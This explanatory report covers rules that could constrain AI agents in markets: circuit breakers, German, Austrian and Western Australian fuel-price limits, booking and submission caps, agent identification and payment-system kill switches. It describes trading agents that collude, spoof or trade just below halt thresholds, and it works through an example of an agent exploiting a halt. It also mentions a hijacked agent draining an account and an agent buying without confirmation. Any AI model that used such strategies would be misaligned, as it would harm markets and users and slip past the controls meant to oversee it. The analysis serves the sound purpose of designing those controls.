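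The Bank has since become more worried about AI agents. In September, Governor Andrew Bailey called for an AI kill switch before regulation is in place (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published later that month, cited recent incidents as evidence that both single agents and groups are hard to control.

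Few financial firms give agents much freedom yet. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms that answered in full, 46 percent used agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2 percent used agents with broad autonomy.

### Simulations of herding

The Bank's main simulation work is a joint project with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) puts language-model agents in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market and compares their decisions with those of simple rule-following managers, to find out what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike. Its outline also includes tests under stress and ways of influencing the agents' behaviour.

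The project was still under way in late November 2026 and had published no results. Its findings may also be more relevant to herding than to halts, because choosing a portfolio is slower than the trading that caused the 2010 crash.

Other simulations give conflicting answers about whether AI agents herd:

- Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic laboratory experiments on investment decisions and found that language models herded less than people.
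- The ECB, the euro area's central bank, simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund. Q-learning programs all withdrew even when the economy was strong. Language models never did so in a strong economy, but were harder to predict when conditions were middling.
- *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, a survey by Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment by Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino in which adding more learning agents made prices more volatile and slowed the market's recovery from shocks.

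Agents that act alike don't always destabilise a market. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) replaced random traders with language models in a simulated market, and prices moved closer to fair value as the models' share of trading grew. However, random traders are an easy standard to beat, and the models had accurate information about how far the price was from fair value. If they had all misread the same news, trading alike could have pushed the price away from fair value.

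*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tested what happens when many AI agents react to the same news. After a single headline, 200 agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna crashed a simulated market in nine of ten runs, and 400 agents crashed it in all five runs. Deeper markets took more agents to crash. Even so, 1,500 agents all trading one share on one model's decisions would be only about 1 percent of the agentic trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026.

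The crashes were deeper when agents decided faster or when fewer traders were looking for bargains, because the market absorbed less of the selling before the agents' next decisions. This supports the case for a pause, which gives buyers time to arrive. But when the researchers added the US price bands, the headline didn't trigger a pause in any of 300 runs. The bands may have contained the selling by themselves, or prices may have fallen without triggering a pause. The paper concludes that a rule based only on price can't replace controls inside the agents' own trading systems.

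### Agents that learn where the trigger is

Aldridge and colleagues warn that learning agents may trade just below the threshold that triggers a halt, or exploit predictable price movements after one. They report no experiment in which agents did either, but both strategies are easy to construct.

Suppose an agent profits from a falling share price and the reference price is $100. It sells until the price reaches $95.50, just inside the 5 percent band. If the price stays there for five minutes, the reference price also falls to $95.50, and the agent can then push the price down to $91.20 without causing a pause. The band still helps somewhat, because it gives bargain hunters five minutes to respond between steps. If their buying pushes the price back up, the agent has sold its shares at a low price without achieving the fall it wanted.

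An agent could also profit by starting a price fall that other agents continue. For example, it might sell 1,000 shares at an average of $99, and similar agents might react by selling until the price reaches $95 and trading pauses. If the share reopens at $96, the first agent can buy back its shares in the auction and make $3,000. This works only if the other agents reliably overreact, and the first agent loses money if the price rebounds above $99 before it can buy.

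An exchange could make halts less predictable by randomly varying the threshold or the length of the pause, much as Hong Kong randomly varies when its closing auction ends. That would make it riskier to trade just short of the threshold, but honest investors would also have to guess when they might be locked out, and some might sell earlier.

Aldridge and colleagues suggest circuit breakers that also respond to order flow, liquidity and signs of coordination between agents. These might catch a slow attack that a price band misses. However, an exchange would have to decide which patterns count as coordination, and would face the same problems of false alarms and disguised behaviour as with spoofing recognisers.

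## Limits on how often sellers may raise prices

Some governments limit how often ordinary sellers may change a price. Unlike a circuit breaker, this limit applies all the time. Most of the evidence comes from petrol stations, which sell a standard product, change its price often and, in several countries, must report every change.

### How fast repricing can keep prices high

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. When they charge the same price, each sells 500 litres an hour and earns 10 cents a litre, or €50 an hour. If one cuts its price by a cent, it attracts all the customers and earns €90 an hour until its rival responds with a price war, in which each station earns only 4 cents a litre, or €20 an hour. If the war lasts six hours, it costs the first station €180 in lost profit.

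If one station cuts its price and its rival notices only a day later, the first station has already gained €960, so undercutting pays. If the rival's software responds within five minutes, the gain is about €3 and the first station is better off leaving its price alone. Fast repricing can therefore keep prices high without any agreement between sellers, much as some learning agents do in simulations.

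Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect among German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it, so the researchers had to infer adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. This is the study's main weakness. Margins rose at adopting stations that had competitors nearby, but not at those without any. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because lower labour costs or better demand predictions should also have helped stations with no competitors and those whose rival hadn't adopted.

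A limit on price changes slows the software down, and a regulator can enforce it with only a list of prices and times, but its value as a remedy depends on which changes it slows. In the example, the threat of a fast price cut by the rival protects the high price. A rule that restricts only increases leaves that threat in place.

### Germany's noon rule

Since 1 April 2026, German petrol stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they may cut them at any time. The *Gesetz zur Einführung eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung von Kraftstoffpreisen* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) allows fines of up to €100,000 and requires the economy ministry to report on the rule after a year.

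The rule was a response to an oil shock, not to manipulation. The governing parties' draft, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung von Kraftstoffpreisen* (2026), cites the fighting in the Middle East, disrupted shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and complaints from drivers who had found a cheap station on an app but saw the price change before they got there. The drafters expected the package to dampen prices by strengthening competition.

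In November 2025, before the shock, Germany's upper chamber, the Bundesrat (2025), had asked the government to examine a similar Austrian rule, or a minimum gap of perhaps three hours before each increase. It noted that the average station changed its prices about 18 times a day, up from four or five in 2012.

Stations already had to report price changes to the Federal Cartel Office almost immediately. Using these reports, the consumer service Mehr-Tanken found apparent breaches at 2,995 of 15,240 stations between 1 April and 11 May, according to DPA's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* (2026). These stations raised prices about 17,000 times outside the permitted period. Mehr-Tanken ignored changes between 11:30 and 12:30 to allow for late or early reports.

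The apparent breaches average only about six increases per offending station in six weeks. Prices used to peak seven or eight times a day. At seven increases a day, the same 15,240 stations would have made about 4.4 million in that period, so the apparent breaches are roughly 0.4 percent of the old number. The independent stations' association blames slow connections between tills, pumps and price boards for the late reports. Punishing real offenders may be harder than finding them. State authorities impose the fines, and SWP's *Wer sanktioniert Spritpreis-Sünder?* describes a backlog of data between the cartel office and district authorities.

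### What happened to petrol prices

The first evaluation, *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026), came from two research institutes, ZEW in Mannheim and DICE in Düsseldorf. It used prices from about 15,000 stations between 18 March and 15 April. The researchers measured each station's margin as its price without taxes, minus the wholesale price in the Amsterdam–Rotterdam–Antwerp region averaged over three days. They used an interrupted time series, which projects forward the level and trend of margins from before the rule and treats any jump on 1 April as the rule's effect. They also adjusted for weekdays and holidays.

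Margins on petrol rose by 5.7 to 6.4 cents a litre, depending on the adjustments. The daily estimates peak at about 8 cents in the first week and then settle just below 6, so the effect had faded somewhat but not disappeared after two weeks. Diesel margins rose by 2.3 to 3.1 cents, but this increase is not statistically significant.

*Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy*, a working paper from the research institute RWI, instead uses a Bayesian structural time-series model to forecast what prices would have been without the rule, then compares the forecast with actual prices.

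| Study | What it measured | Petrol | Diesel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Margin without taxes | Up 5.7 to 6.4 cents | No clear effect |
| *Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy* | Retail price | Up nearly 5 cents | No discernible effect |

The two results are less similar than they look. The 5.7-cent increase is in the margin before Germany's 19 percent value-added tax, so drivers pay about 6.8 cents more per litre, or €3.40 on a 50-litre tank. The RWI figure is almost 2 cents lower than that if it already includes the tax, as retail prices normally do. Both studies also cover the same event in the same country, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate trials would be.

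Both use posted prices, and drivers may have paid less than these suggest. After the rule began, petrol was cheapest from about 7 a.m. until noon and most expensive from noon until about 4 p.m. Someone who learned to fill up at 11 a.m. could avoid much of the increase. Jung and colleagues could not measure how many people did this, because their data contain no sales volumes.

The rule reduced the number of price changes. The government's first review, reported in Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* in June, found six or seven changes a day and steadier prices, but probably not lower ones. In July the cartel office also found clearly fewer price fluctuations, according to *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *ADAC fordert Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026) reports that the motoring club ADAC complains of larger price swings within the day. Both could be true,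 since one large increase at noon can replace seven small ones and still widen the gap between the day's highest and lowest price.

### How much the oil shock explains

The rule took effect at every German station on the same day, so Jung and colleagues had no exempt or later-starting German stations to compare against. They therefore have to assume that margins would have continued on their earlier path without the rule. That is a strong assumption, because a war had pushed up oil prices a month earlier.

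Petrol margins might have risen without the new rule. Retail prices tend to rise quickly when oil becomes more expensive and fall slowly when it becomes cheaper, and the cartel office had already found this pattern in Germany. If wholesale petrol prices eased in early April, slow cuts at the pump would have widened margins, and using a three-day average of wholesale prices removes only part of this delay. ZEW's *The 12 O'Clock Fuel Regulation* adds that petrol prices had been slower than diesel prices to adjust to the war. Some of the April increase may have been petrol catching up.

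The largest estimates also coincide with Easter, which ran from Good Friday on 3 April to Easter Monday on 6 April. Adjusting for holidays barely changes the average effect, but two weeks that include only one Easter can't separate the rule's effect from the holiday's very well. The same law tightened controls on wholesale fuel prices from 1 April, although this should have lowered prices if it had any immediate effect.

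However, petrol margins stayed within about 2 cents of their starting level during the two weeks before the rule, then jumped as soon as it began. A gradual return to normal after the oil shock would not produce such a sudden jump.

The diesel result is too imprecise to show that the rule had no effect. The fully adjusted estimate is 2.3 cents, give or take about 5 cents, so it is compatible with a small fall or with the same increase as for petrol. Diesel margins had swung between roughly 15 cents below and 5 cents above their starting level even before 1 April. There is fairly strong evidence that the rule failed to make petrol cheaper in its first weeks, but how much the rule contributed to the increase of 5 or 6 cents is uncertain.

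### The campaign to abolish the rule

Opposition grew over the summer. In August, dpa-AFX's *Freie Tankstellen fordern Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel* (2026) reported that just over two thirds of those surveyed by the independent stations' association wanted to scrap the rule completely. This is surprising, because margins had risen most at small chains and independents. In the estimate with all adjustments, petrol margins rose by 6.7 cents at small brands and 5.9 cents at large ones. Perhaps the gain didn't last, or the stations lost customers, or their operators dislike guessing the right price for a whole day.

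On 23 September, ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reported that drivers now knew when to fill up but had not seen the lower prices they had hoped for. The same day, ADAC called for the rule's abolition. dpa-AFX's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026) reported that the Bundesrat would take up the rule on Friday, 25 September, at Schleswig-Holstein's initiative.

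The Bundesrat could not end the rule by itself. The government can suspend it by ordinance only with the consent of both chambers, and a repeal would have to pass the Bundestag. The economy ministry's report, due after the rule's first year, should have the advantage of covering calmer months as well as the oil shock.

### Why a ban on later increases can raise the price now

A seller who cannot raise the price later has a reason to charge more now. Suppose a fuel station pays €1.50 a litre before taxes and wants to earn 10 cents on each litre. On one day in five, the wholesale price jumps by 10 cents just after noon and stays there.

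| | Price on the four quiet days | Price on the day of the jump | Average price | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to raise prices | €1.60 | €1.70 | €1.62 | 10 cents |
| Noon rule, no extra margin | €1.60 | €1.60 | €1.60 | 8 cents |
| Noon rule, with extra margin | €1.62 | €1.62 | €1.62 | 10 cents |

Under the noon rule, the station has to include a 2-cent margin in each day's price to cover the risk of being stuck with a low one. Drivers pay more on quiet days and less when the wholesale price jumps. The average price is the same as before, so the margin works like insurance and doesn't by itself make petrol more expensive in the long run. But a study of a short period with few upward jumps would find higher margins.

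The risk margin should shrink as the next noon approaches, since fewer hours remain in which the station's costs could rise while it cannot raise its price. This fits the new daily pattern of high prices after noon and low ones the next morning. But for the risk margin to explain an extra 5 or 6 cents, stations would have to expect a 10-cent jump on more than half of all days, which is hard to believe in an ordinary market, though less so during a war.

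The rule can also raise average prices because a station can correct a price that is too high faster than one that is too low. Suppose a station doesn't know whether its rival will charge €1.60 or €1.66 at noon. If it chooses €1.66 and the rival chooses €1.60, it can match the lower price within minutes. If it chooses €1.60 and the rival chooses €1.66, it can't go up to €1.66 until the next day. Both stations therefore have a reason to start high and cut their prices later if necessary.

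A fixed hour also removes the risk of raising prices first, which used to hold prices down. After a round of cuts, station owners want to raise prices again, but the first to do so loses customers until the others follow. At noon they can all raise prices together without talking to each other. In Germany, six companies account for 84 percent of sales, so few companies have to raise prices for the others to follow.

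The noon rule also makes price wars more expensive. In the first example, a war lasted six hours and cost the undercutting station €180. If the same war starts at 2 p.m. under the rule, neither station can restore its price for 22 hours, and the cost rises to €660. The rival's software can still match a cut in five minutes, so the rule makes undercutting less attractive. Undercutting could become more attractive if enough drivers learned to wait for the cheapest hour, because stations would then compete harder for them late in the morning.

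Neither German evaluation tested these explanations directly or compared stations that use pricing software with those that don't. It is therefore unknown whether the rule weakened algorithmic coordination, strengthened it or made no difference.

### Whether noon was the wrong hour

Before the law took effect, Siemroth (2026) argued in *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit* that the hour at which stations may raise prices affects price levels. Morning commuters have little time to compare stations, while evening drivers are more willing to shop around. In February 2026, weekday prices averaged 187.9 cents at 7 a.m. and 178.1 cents at 7 p.m. If stations could raise prices only at 7 a.m., they could keep most of this pattern.

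In Siemroth's model of two competing stations, the price at each hour is:

Price = *c* + *τ* / *λ*

Here *c* is the cost of a litre, *τ* reflects how inconvenient it is to drive to the other station, and *λ* is the share of drivers who compare prices. With *c* at 150 cents and *τ* at 28.1 cents, a *λ* of 1 gives the evening price of 178.1 cents and a *λ* of 0.742 gives the morning peak. Siemroth worked out these shares from the prices, so the close fit is not evidence for the model.

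A station that has to charge one price over several hours sets it using the traffic-weighted average of *λ*. For just the morning and evening hours above, if traffic is the same in both, separate prices average 183.0 cents, while a single price would be 182.3 cents. The single price is lower because stations that charge separate prices gain more from overcharging commuters than they give up to evening drivers.

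If stations may raise prices only at 11 a.m., a station that cuts its price in the evening can't raise it again until after the next morning's rush. In the model, stations settle on a constant 180.7 cents a litre all day, which saves drivers an average of 0.199 cents a litre compared with unrestricted pricing. Commuters pay less, but people who used to fill up in the evening pay more.

The five best hours in the model are 11, 1, 2, 3 and 10, in that order. Applying the same method to the published hourly figures gives a saving of about 0.19 cents for noon, almost as much as for 11. By this measure, the German government lost almost nothing by choosing noon.

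*Tackling High Fuel Prices* (Rengier and Preetz, 2026) reports that Justus Haucap, who co-wrote the first evaluation, suggested 8 p.m. to parliament instead. Drivers refuel most between 6 and 8 p.m., and prices would be lowest just before an increase at 8. In Siemroth's model, 8 p.m. saves only about 0.1 cents, because stations can keep prices high through the morning rush and cut them later. But the model assumes that drivers don't change when they buy, and the case for 8 p.m. depends partly on making the cheapest time convenient.

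Whichever hour the rule permits for price increases, the average price in this model falls or stays the same, so no choice of hour could raise it by 5 cents. The model also predicts nearly constant prices under a noon rule, whereas actual prices jump at noon and fall until the next morning. It keeps costs constant all day and leaves out tacit coordination. If the noon rule did raise prices, the cause is probably something the model omits.

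### Austria's mixed record

Austria has allowed only one increase a day, at noon, since 2011. Rengier and Preetz, lawyers who advised a major oil company on the German law, call the evidence from Austria mixed. The studies they and Siemroth cite used quite different methods:

- Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert (2021) compared Austria with a weighted combination of other countries and found a substantial short-run fall in prices.
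- Dewenter, Heimeshoff and Lüth (2017) also concluded that the rule lowered prices.
- Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2025) found no statistically significant effect, and suggested that greater price transparency may have offset some of the initial fall over time.
- Obradovits (2014) showed in a theoretical model that the rule can weaken competition and raise prices.
- Haucap and Müller (2012) reached an unfavourable result in a laboratory experiment.

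Studies of actual Austrian prices range from finding lower prices to finding no clear change, and the warnings come from a model and a laboratory. This is a better record than Germany's. One possible reason is that Austria publishes the prices of only the cheaper half of stations, while Germany publishes all of them, as Jung and colleagues point out. An Austrian station therefore has a reason to cut its price soon after noon, to stay in the listings. Austria also adopted its rule without an oil shock on the scale of 2026, so stations had less risk to insure against.

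### Western Australia's 24-hour rule

Western Australia restricts price cuts as well as increases. Since 2001, fuel stations have had to submit the next day's price by 2 p.m. and keep it for 24 hours from 6 a.m. The state publishes the prices in advance.

| | Germany | Austria | Western Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increases | Once a day, at noon | Once a day, at noon | Once a day, at 6 a.m. |
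| Cuts | Any time | Any time | Once a day, at 6 a.m. |
| Prices the public can see | All stations | Cheaper half | All stations, from the afternoon before |

Unlike the German rule, this one slows a rival's response to a price cut. The undercutting station in the first example would keep its advantage for a full day and gain €960. But its rival can still punish it by starting a price war the next morning. That would cost the undercutting station €30 an hour and wipe out its gain after 32 hours, so the rival only has to keep prices low for two days.

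Petrol stations in Perth did learn to coordinate, as Byrne and de Roos found in *Learning to Coordinate* (2019) using 15 years of prices from every station in the city. Around 2010, BP, one of the largest sellers, began experimenting with price increases that its competitors could copy. Over about three years, the big chains settled on a pattern of raising prices on Thursdays and then cutting them by about 2 cents a day until the next increase. Their margins rose. Byrne and de Roos found no need to assume that the companies had communicated except through their prices.

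The 24-hour rule may have made coordination easier, but it did not make this pattern inevitable, since the rule had been in force for about nine years before the pattern began to form. Every company could see exactly what its rivals had charged, and nobody could confuse a deliberate signal with one of a dozen price changes that day. A chain that led an increase still risked losing customers for 24 hours, but that risk was small once everyone expected the jump on Thursday.

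## Which constraints carry over to AI agents

Perth's petrol chains learned to raise prices together on Thursdays by adapting to the existing rules, without breaking any. In *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026) expect AI agents to adapt to market rules in the same way. Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. Inverso and colleagues argue that in a market, alignment is also a property of the rules, because agents may learn whatever the rules reward.

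### Alignment as a property of the rules

Suppose a pension fund trains an agent to buy shares cheaply. Continuous trading rewards speed, so the agent may learn to snipe outdated quotes, although nobody at the fund wanted this. The fund could retrain it, but other firms' agents could still make the same profit. In a batch auction, speed is worth little, so an agent that learns from its profits has little reason to race.

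Inverso and colleagues call the rules for entering, ranking and matching orders the "market core". They want designers to write these rules as a mathematical model and then prove what can and cannot happen under them. In the model they are developing, compatible buy and sell orders react to produce trades, and a better-priced order blocks a worse one from trading first. A proof can cover every possible sequence of events, including those that never occur in a simulation.

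Such a proof could establish, for example, that the market never leaves a buyer at $10.02 and a seller at $10.01 both waiting. Proving anything about manipulation is harder. Inverso and colleagues accept that sniping and similar strategies depend on how traders respond to the rules, not on the rules alone. The properties that are easiest to prove are therefore the least relevant to stopping harmful agents.

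The position paper, written for a 2026 workshop, contains no experiments, proofs or new market rules, and it doesn't estimate how much bad behaviour a change of rules would remove. Some evidence from elsewhere supports its main claim. Byrd's learning agent, for instance, could not spoof when it was unable to place waiting orders. The paper's argument that designers should formalise the rules before anyone studies how agents behave under them is less convincing. When Italy and India introduced similar fees on orders, liquidity fell in one country and rose in the other, which a model of the fees alone would not have predicted.

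### Market rules and their counterparts

Most of the market rules have a counterpart that an online marketplace, a booking site or a company's internal network could apply to AI agents. The examples in the last column also apply to people or ordinary software.

| Market rule | Constraint on AI agents | Harmful strategy it blocks | Honest use it burdens | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee on messages | Charge or deposit for each action | Flooding a service with requests | Tasks that need thousands of small requests | Ethereum's fee on every transaction |
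| Limit on orders per second | Cap on actions per agent | Flooding and hoarding | Agents that act for many people | India's limit of 10 orders a second for unregistered retail algorithms |
| Minimum resting time | Offers that stay binding for a set period | Bait offers that vanish when someone accepts | Sellers whose costs change suddenly | Western Australia's 24-hour fuel prices |
| Batch auction | Processing requests in rounds | Taking scarce items by being fastest | Urgent requests | CoW Protocol |
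| Speed bump | Waiting period before irreversible acts | Emptying an account before its owner notices | Urgent payments | Time locks on some blockchain contracts |
| Limited order-book disclosure | Limits on what agents see of one another | False signals of demand, matching rivals' prices | Comparing offers, sharing out work | South Korea's ten-price display |
| Circuit breaker | Automatic suspension beyond a set limit | Runaway losses and chain reactions | Everyone who relies on the suspended agent | US price bands for single shares |

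The waiting period changes most when it is moved from markets to AI agents. IEX delays orders by 350 microseconds so that its software can update prices. A company that lets an agent pay its bills needs a delay long enough for a person to react. If somebody checks the account once a day, a 12-hour wait on outgoing transfers gives them a chance to stop about half of the fraudulent ones, and a 24-hour wait gives them a chance to stop all of them. But with a 24-hour wait, every supplier gets paid a day late. The company could exempt suppliers it has paid before, but then a hijacked agent could send $5 to a new account, wait a day, and send $50,000 to the same account without a delay.

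Processing requests in rounds creates a different problem when the items are free. In an auction, the price determines which of two people gets a share they both want. A clinic that gave out free appointments in rounds would have to draw lots, so an agent that sent 20 requests would have 20 chances to win.

Hiding agents from one another makes it harder for them to match each other's prices, but it would not correct the learning bias that Dou and colleagues found, because those agents kept trading conservatively without reacting to their rivals.

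### A cap on bookings

Suppose a website lists 200 restaurant tables each evening, and anyone can book or cancel for free. A reseller's agent books 100 tables as soon as the site releases them. It sells 30 bookings for $20 each and cancels the other 70 an hour before dinner. The reseller makes $600 a day, and many of the 70 tables stay empty.

The site can't identify the reseller from a single booking, because honest customers also book tables and sometimes cancel. But it could limit each agent to five bookings a day. If the reseller can't predict which bookings will sell, they earn an average of $6 each, so the cap cuts the reseller's daily income from $600 to $30.

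The cap doesn't affect a family's agent that books one table a week, but it stops a hotel's agent from booking tables for 40 groups of guests. The site could give hotels a higher limit, as India does for investors who register their algorithms, but it would then have to check that each applicant is really a hotel.

### When one operator becomes many

The reseller's obvious response is to open 20 accounts and run an agent on each. With five bookings per account, it has its 100 tables back. The table shows its daily profit under different rules, if accounts are free and 30 percent of its bookings sell:

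| Rule | One account | 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | $600 | $600 |
| At most five bookings a day | $30 | $600 |
| Five free bookings a day, then $7 each | $30 | $600 |
| $7 for every booking | Nothing | Nothing |
| $10 deposit, returned if the diners arrive | Nothing | Nothing |

In the last two rows the reseller gives up, because 100 bookings would bring in $600 and cost $700. Opening more accounts doesn't help, because the site charges per booking. A free allowance fails because the reseller gets another one with each new account.

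The deposit burdens honest customers much less than the fee does. The reseller loses it on 70 percent of its bookings, for an average loss of $7 per booking. A customer who misses one booking in 20 loses an average of 50 cents per booking. Because the reseller loses 14 times as much per booking as this customer, the deposit meets the condition for separating harmful from honest use more easily than the fee does.

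The deposit also changes how the reseller behaves. Suppose the reseller concentrates on popular restaurants and sells 60 percent of its bookings. Each booking then earns $12 on average and loses $4 in deposits, so reselling is profitable again, and the site would need a deposit of more than $30 to stop it. Even so, fewer tables stay empty, which helps the restaurants but not the diners who pay $20 for a booking that used to be free.

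A charge for opening an account can make a free allowance harder to exploit. Let *c* be the fee for each booking beyond the allowance, *r* the cost of another account, and *A* the number of free bookings an account provides during its life. A large operator chooses the cheaper way to get more bookings, so each extra booking costs it:

The smaller of *c* and *r* ÷ *A*

An account that lasts 30 days provides 150 free bookings. To raise the cost of each booking above $6, the site would have to charge more than $900 for an account, and a family that books four tables a month would pay the same charge. If the site could recognise and close the reseller's accounts after a day, each would provide only five free bookings and a charge of just over $30 would be enough, but the cap was supposed to work without the site having to recognise resellers.

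Some market rules are harder than others to evade by splitting activity among accounts. Milan's fee allows 100 free orders for each trade, so a firm with 1,000 trades gets 100,000 free orders however it divides them among accounts. China's threshold of 300 messages a second applies to each account, so ten accounts could stay under it by sending 299 each, or 2,990 in total, unless the exchange combines accounts with the same owner. Exchanges can do this because they or their brokers know who their customers are, but many websites don't know who their users are.

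### Caps on research papers

Academic conferences have begun to limit submissions because AI tools let each author produce many more papers. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets each author appear on at most five submissions to its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports about 800 submissions for each of the previous two meetings and predicts 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new policies. The day after the deadline, STOC's public list contained 1,665 papers.

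This shows that a limit per author doesn't keep the total near its old level when more people submit, or when the same people submit more papers within the limit. Only 333 people, each submitting five papers alone, would produce 1,665.

The rise in STOC submissions doesn't show that the cap failed. Without the cap, the total might have been 1,700 or 3,000, and there was no second, uncapped STOC to compare. STOC's submissions more than doubled, while those to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, rose by 50 and 66 percent, but the conferences have different deadlines and standards. STOC also changed several other rules at once. According to its call for papers, authors must be human, give their names, and post each paper publicly before the deadline. These rules may have discouraged some authors, so even a fall in submissions would have been hard to attribute to the cap.

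The number of papers, like message traffic on an exchange, is also a poor measure of harm, since many of the extra papers may be good. A more useful test would be to count how many authors have exactly five papers, because a cap can only restrain people who reach it. At least one author reached it. The public list includes names, so anyone could make this count.

STOC added work for each paper, which authors can't avoid by splitting up their submissions. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a 20 to 30 minute video for each paper, presented by an author who is visible on screen, so an author with five papers has to arrange five videos. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The video takes little effort for authors who understand their work and much more for those who would first have to learn what an AI system wrote for them. The videos were due two weeks after the papers,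 and STOC treats a paper without one as withdrawn. The count of 1,665 comes from before that deadline, so it doesn't show how many papers the requirement removed.

Other research caps are easier to get around. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, a public server for research papers, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes the limit as a stopgap, after monthly submissions had nearly doubled in two years to 40,363 and had generated almost 9,000 support requests in September. Because the limit applies to the person who submits, not to each author, the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. A team of ten that writes all its papers together could submit 20 a month without breaking the rule.

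arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4 percent more than in September, but one month is too short to tell whether the author cap slowed the growth.

The machine-learning conference ICLR limits each author to 20 papers, a number that fewer than 0.2 percent of authors exceeded the year before. Submissions still tripled, from 20,000 to 60,000. A much stricter limit allows each author only one paper whose authors all lack the publication record that ICLR requires of its reviewers. In 2026, about 20 percent of submissions had no author on the list of reviewers, and these were accepted about half as often as the rest.

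ICLR acknowledges that the stricter rule gives established researchers an incentive to offer "gift authorships" on papers they didn't work on. It also accepts that the rule may hold back experienced researchers from other fields and junior researchers with several good papers waiting. The rule is aimed at low-quality papers, but ICLR says that many papers by unqualified authors were excellent.

### What agent identification would have to provide

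A conference can count each named author's papers. To limit agents' bookings in a similar way, the restaurant website needs a record of which person or company owns each agent, not just each agent's name. Then 20 agents with one owner would share one allowance of five bookings.

The identity also has to persist across accounts, so that if the site suspends the reseller, the reseller can't return the next morning with a clean record. Other people must not be able to forge or copy it, or the reseller could use up honest customers' allowances. Somebody must also be answerable for what the agent does. Munday says in *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* that people who deploy agents remain legally responsible for them, but a platform can use this only if it can find out who those people are.

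No common system does all of this yet. Munday describes a move from "know your customer", the checks banks make on new clients, to "know your agent". Visa and Mastercard are developing their own schemes for identifying agents, and users of the Ethereum blockchain have developed another, ERC-8004. These schemes are not consistent with one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), lists agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on.

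Using one identity on every platform would also make people easy to track. An issuer could reduce this risk by giving each owner a different code on each platform. The restaurant site could then count one owner's agents without learning the owner's name. However, it could not warn other sites about a reseller it had suspended unless the issuer agreed to link the codes.

Even perfect identification would not stop people from lending their identities. The reseller could pay 20 strangers $2 a day each to book through their accounts, which would cost $40 and leave $560 of its $600 profit. Gift authorship gets a paper past ICLR's limit in much the same way. A deposit on each booking would still work, because somebody has to pay it no matter who owns the account.

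### Payment systems as an enforcement point

Banks already verify their customers, which is one reason to enforce limits on agents through payments. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (Denton, 2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, gives further reasons. An agent with money can hire people, advertise, or buy computing power to run copies of itself. Payments are easy to count, and most of them pass through a small number of banks and card networks that can see and refuse them. These firms already have to block money laundering and payments to people under sanctions.

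Denton suggests that owners could have to register any wallet an agent controls, and that regulators could limit the number, value or purpose of its payments. Unusual payments could trigger a review, and authorities could prepare powers to cut agents off in an emergency, which Denton compares to a kill switch. Those powers would stop agents from spending, whereas the guardrails Breeden discussed in her speech for the Bank would stop them from trading. Staff write for the blog in a personal capacity, so Denton's suggestions are not Bank policy.

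These limits would not require anyone to understand an agent's reasoning, and the authorities could loosen them if agents turned out to be safer than expected. A bank could also apply a single limit to all of a customer's wallets combined. If the limit is $50 a day, someone with 20 agents could then spend $50 a day in total instead of $1,000.

Denton mentions a journalist's AI agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31 without asking for confirmation. A spending limit of $50 a day would have allowed that purchase but blocked a second one at the same price that day.

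The main difficulty is knowing which payments come from agents. If someone gives an agent their ordinary card details, the agent's payments look to the bank like the customer's own. Registering agents works only if their owners comply, and owners with something to hide have the strongest reason not to. A bank could apply the same limit to everyone, but that could block large payments people need to make, such as a deposit on a house.

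Agents could also use cryptocurrency. Denton replies that they would still need to exchange it for ordinary money to buy most things, and that regulators can watch the firms that do this. This reply is reasonable for now, but it would weaken if more companies that sell computing power or labour accepted cryptocurrency directly.

Munday, who also writes for the staff blog, expects agents to make faster, smaller and more frequent payments than people do, which would make a fee on each payment expensive for honest users. Suppose an agent researching a market makes 2,000 lookups at a tenth of a cent each. The data costs $2, but a fee of 5 cents per payment would add $100. A limit on the total amount spent would hardly affect this agent, so that kind of limit suits small payments better than a fee or a limit on the number of payments.

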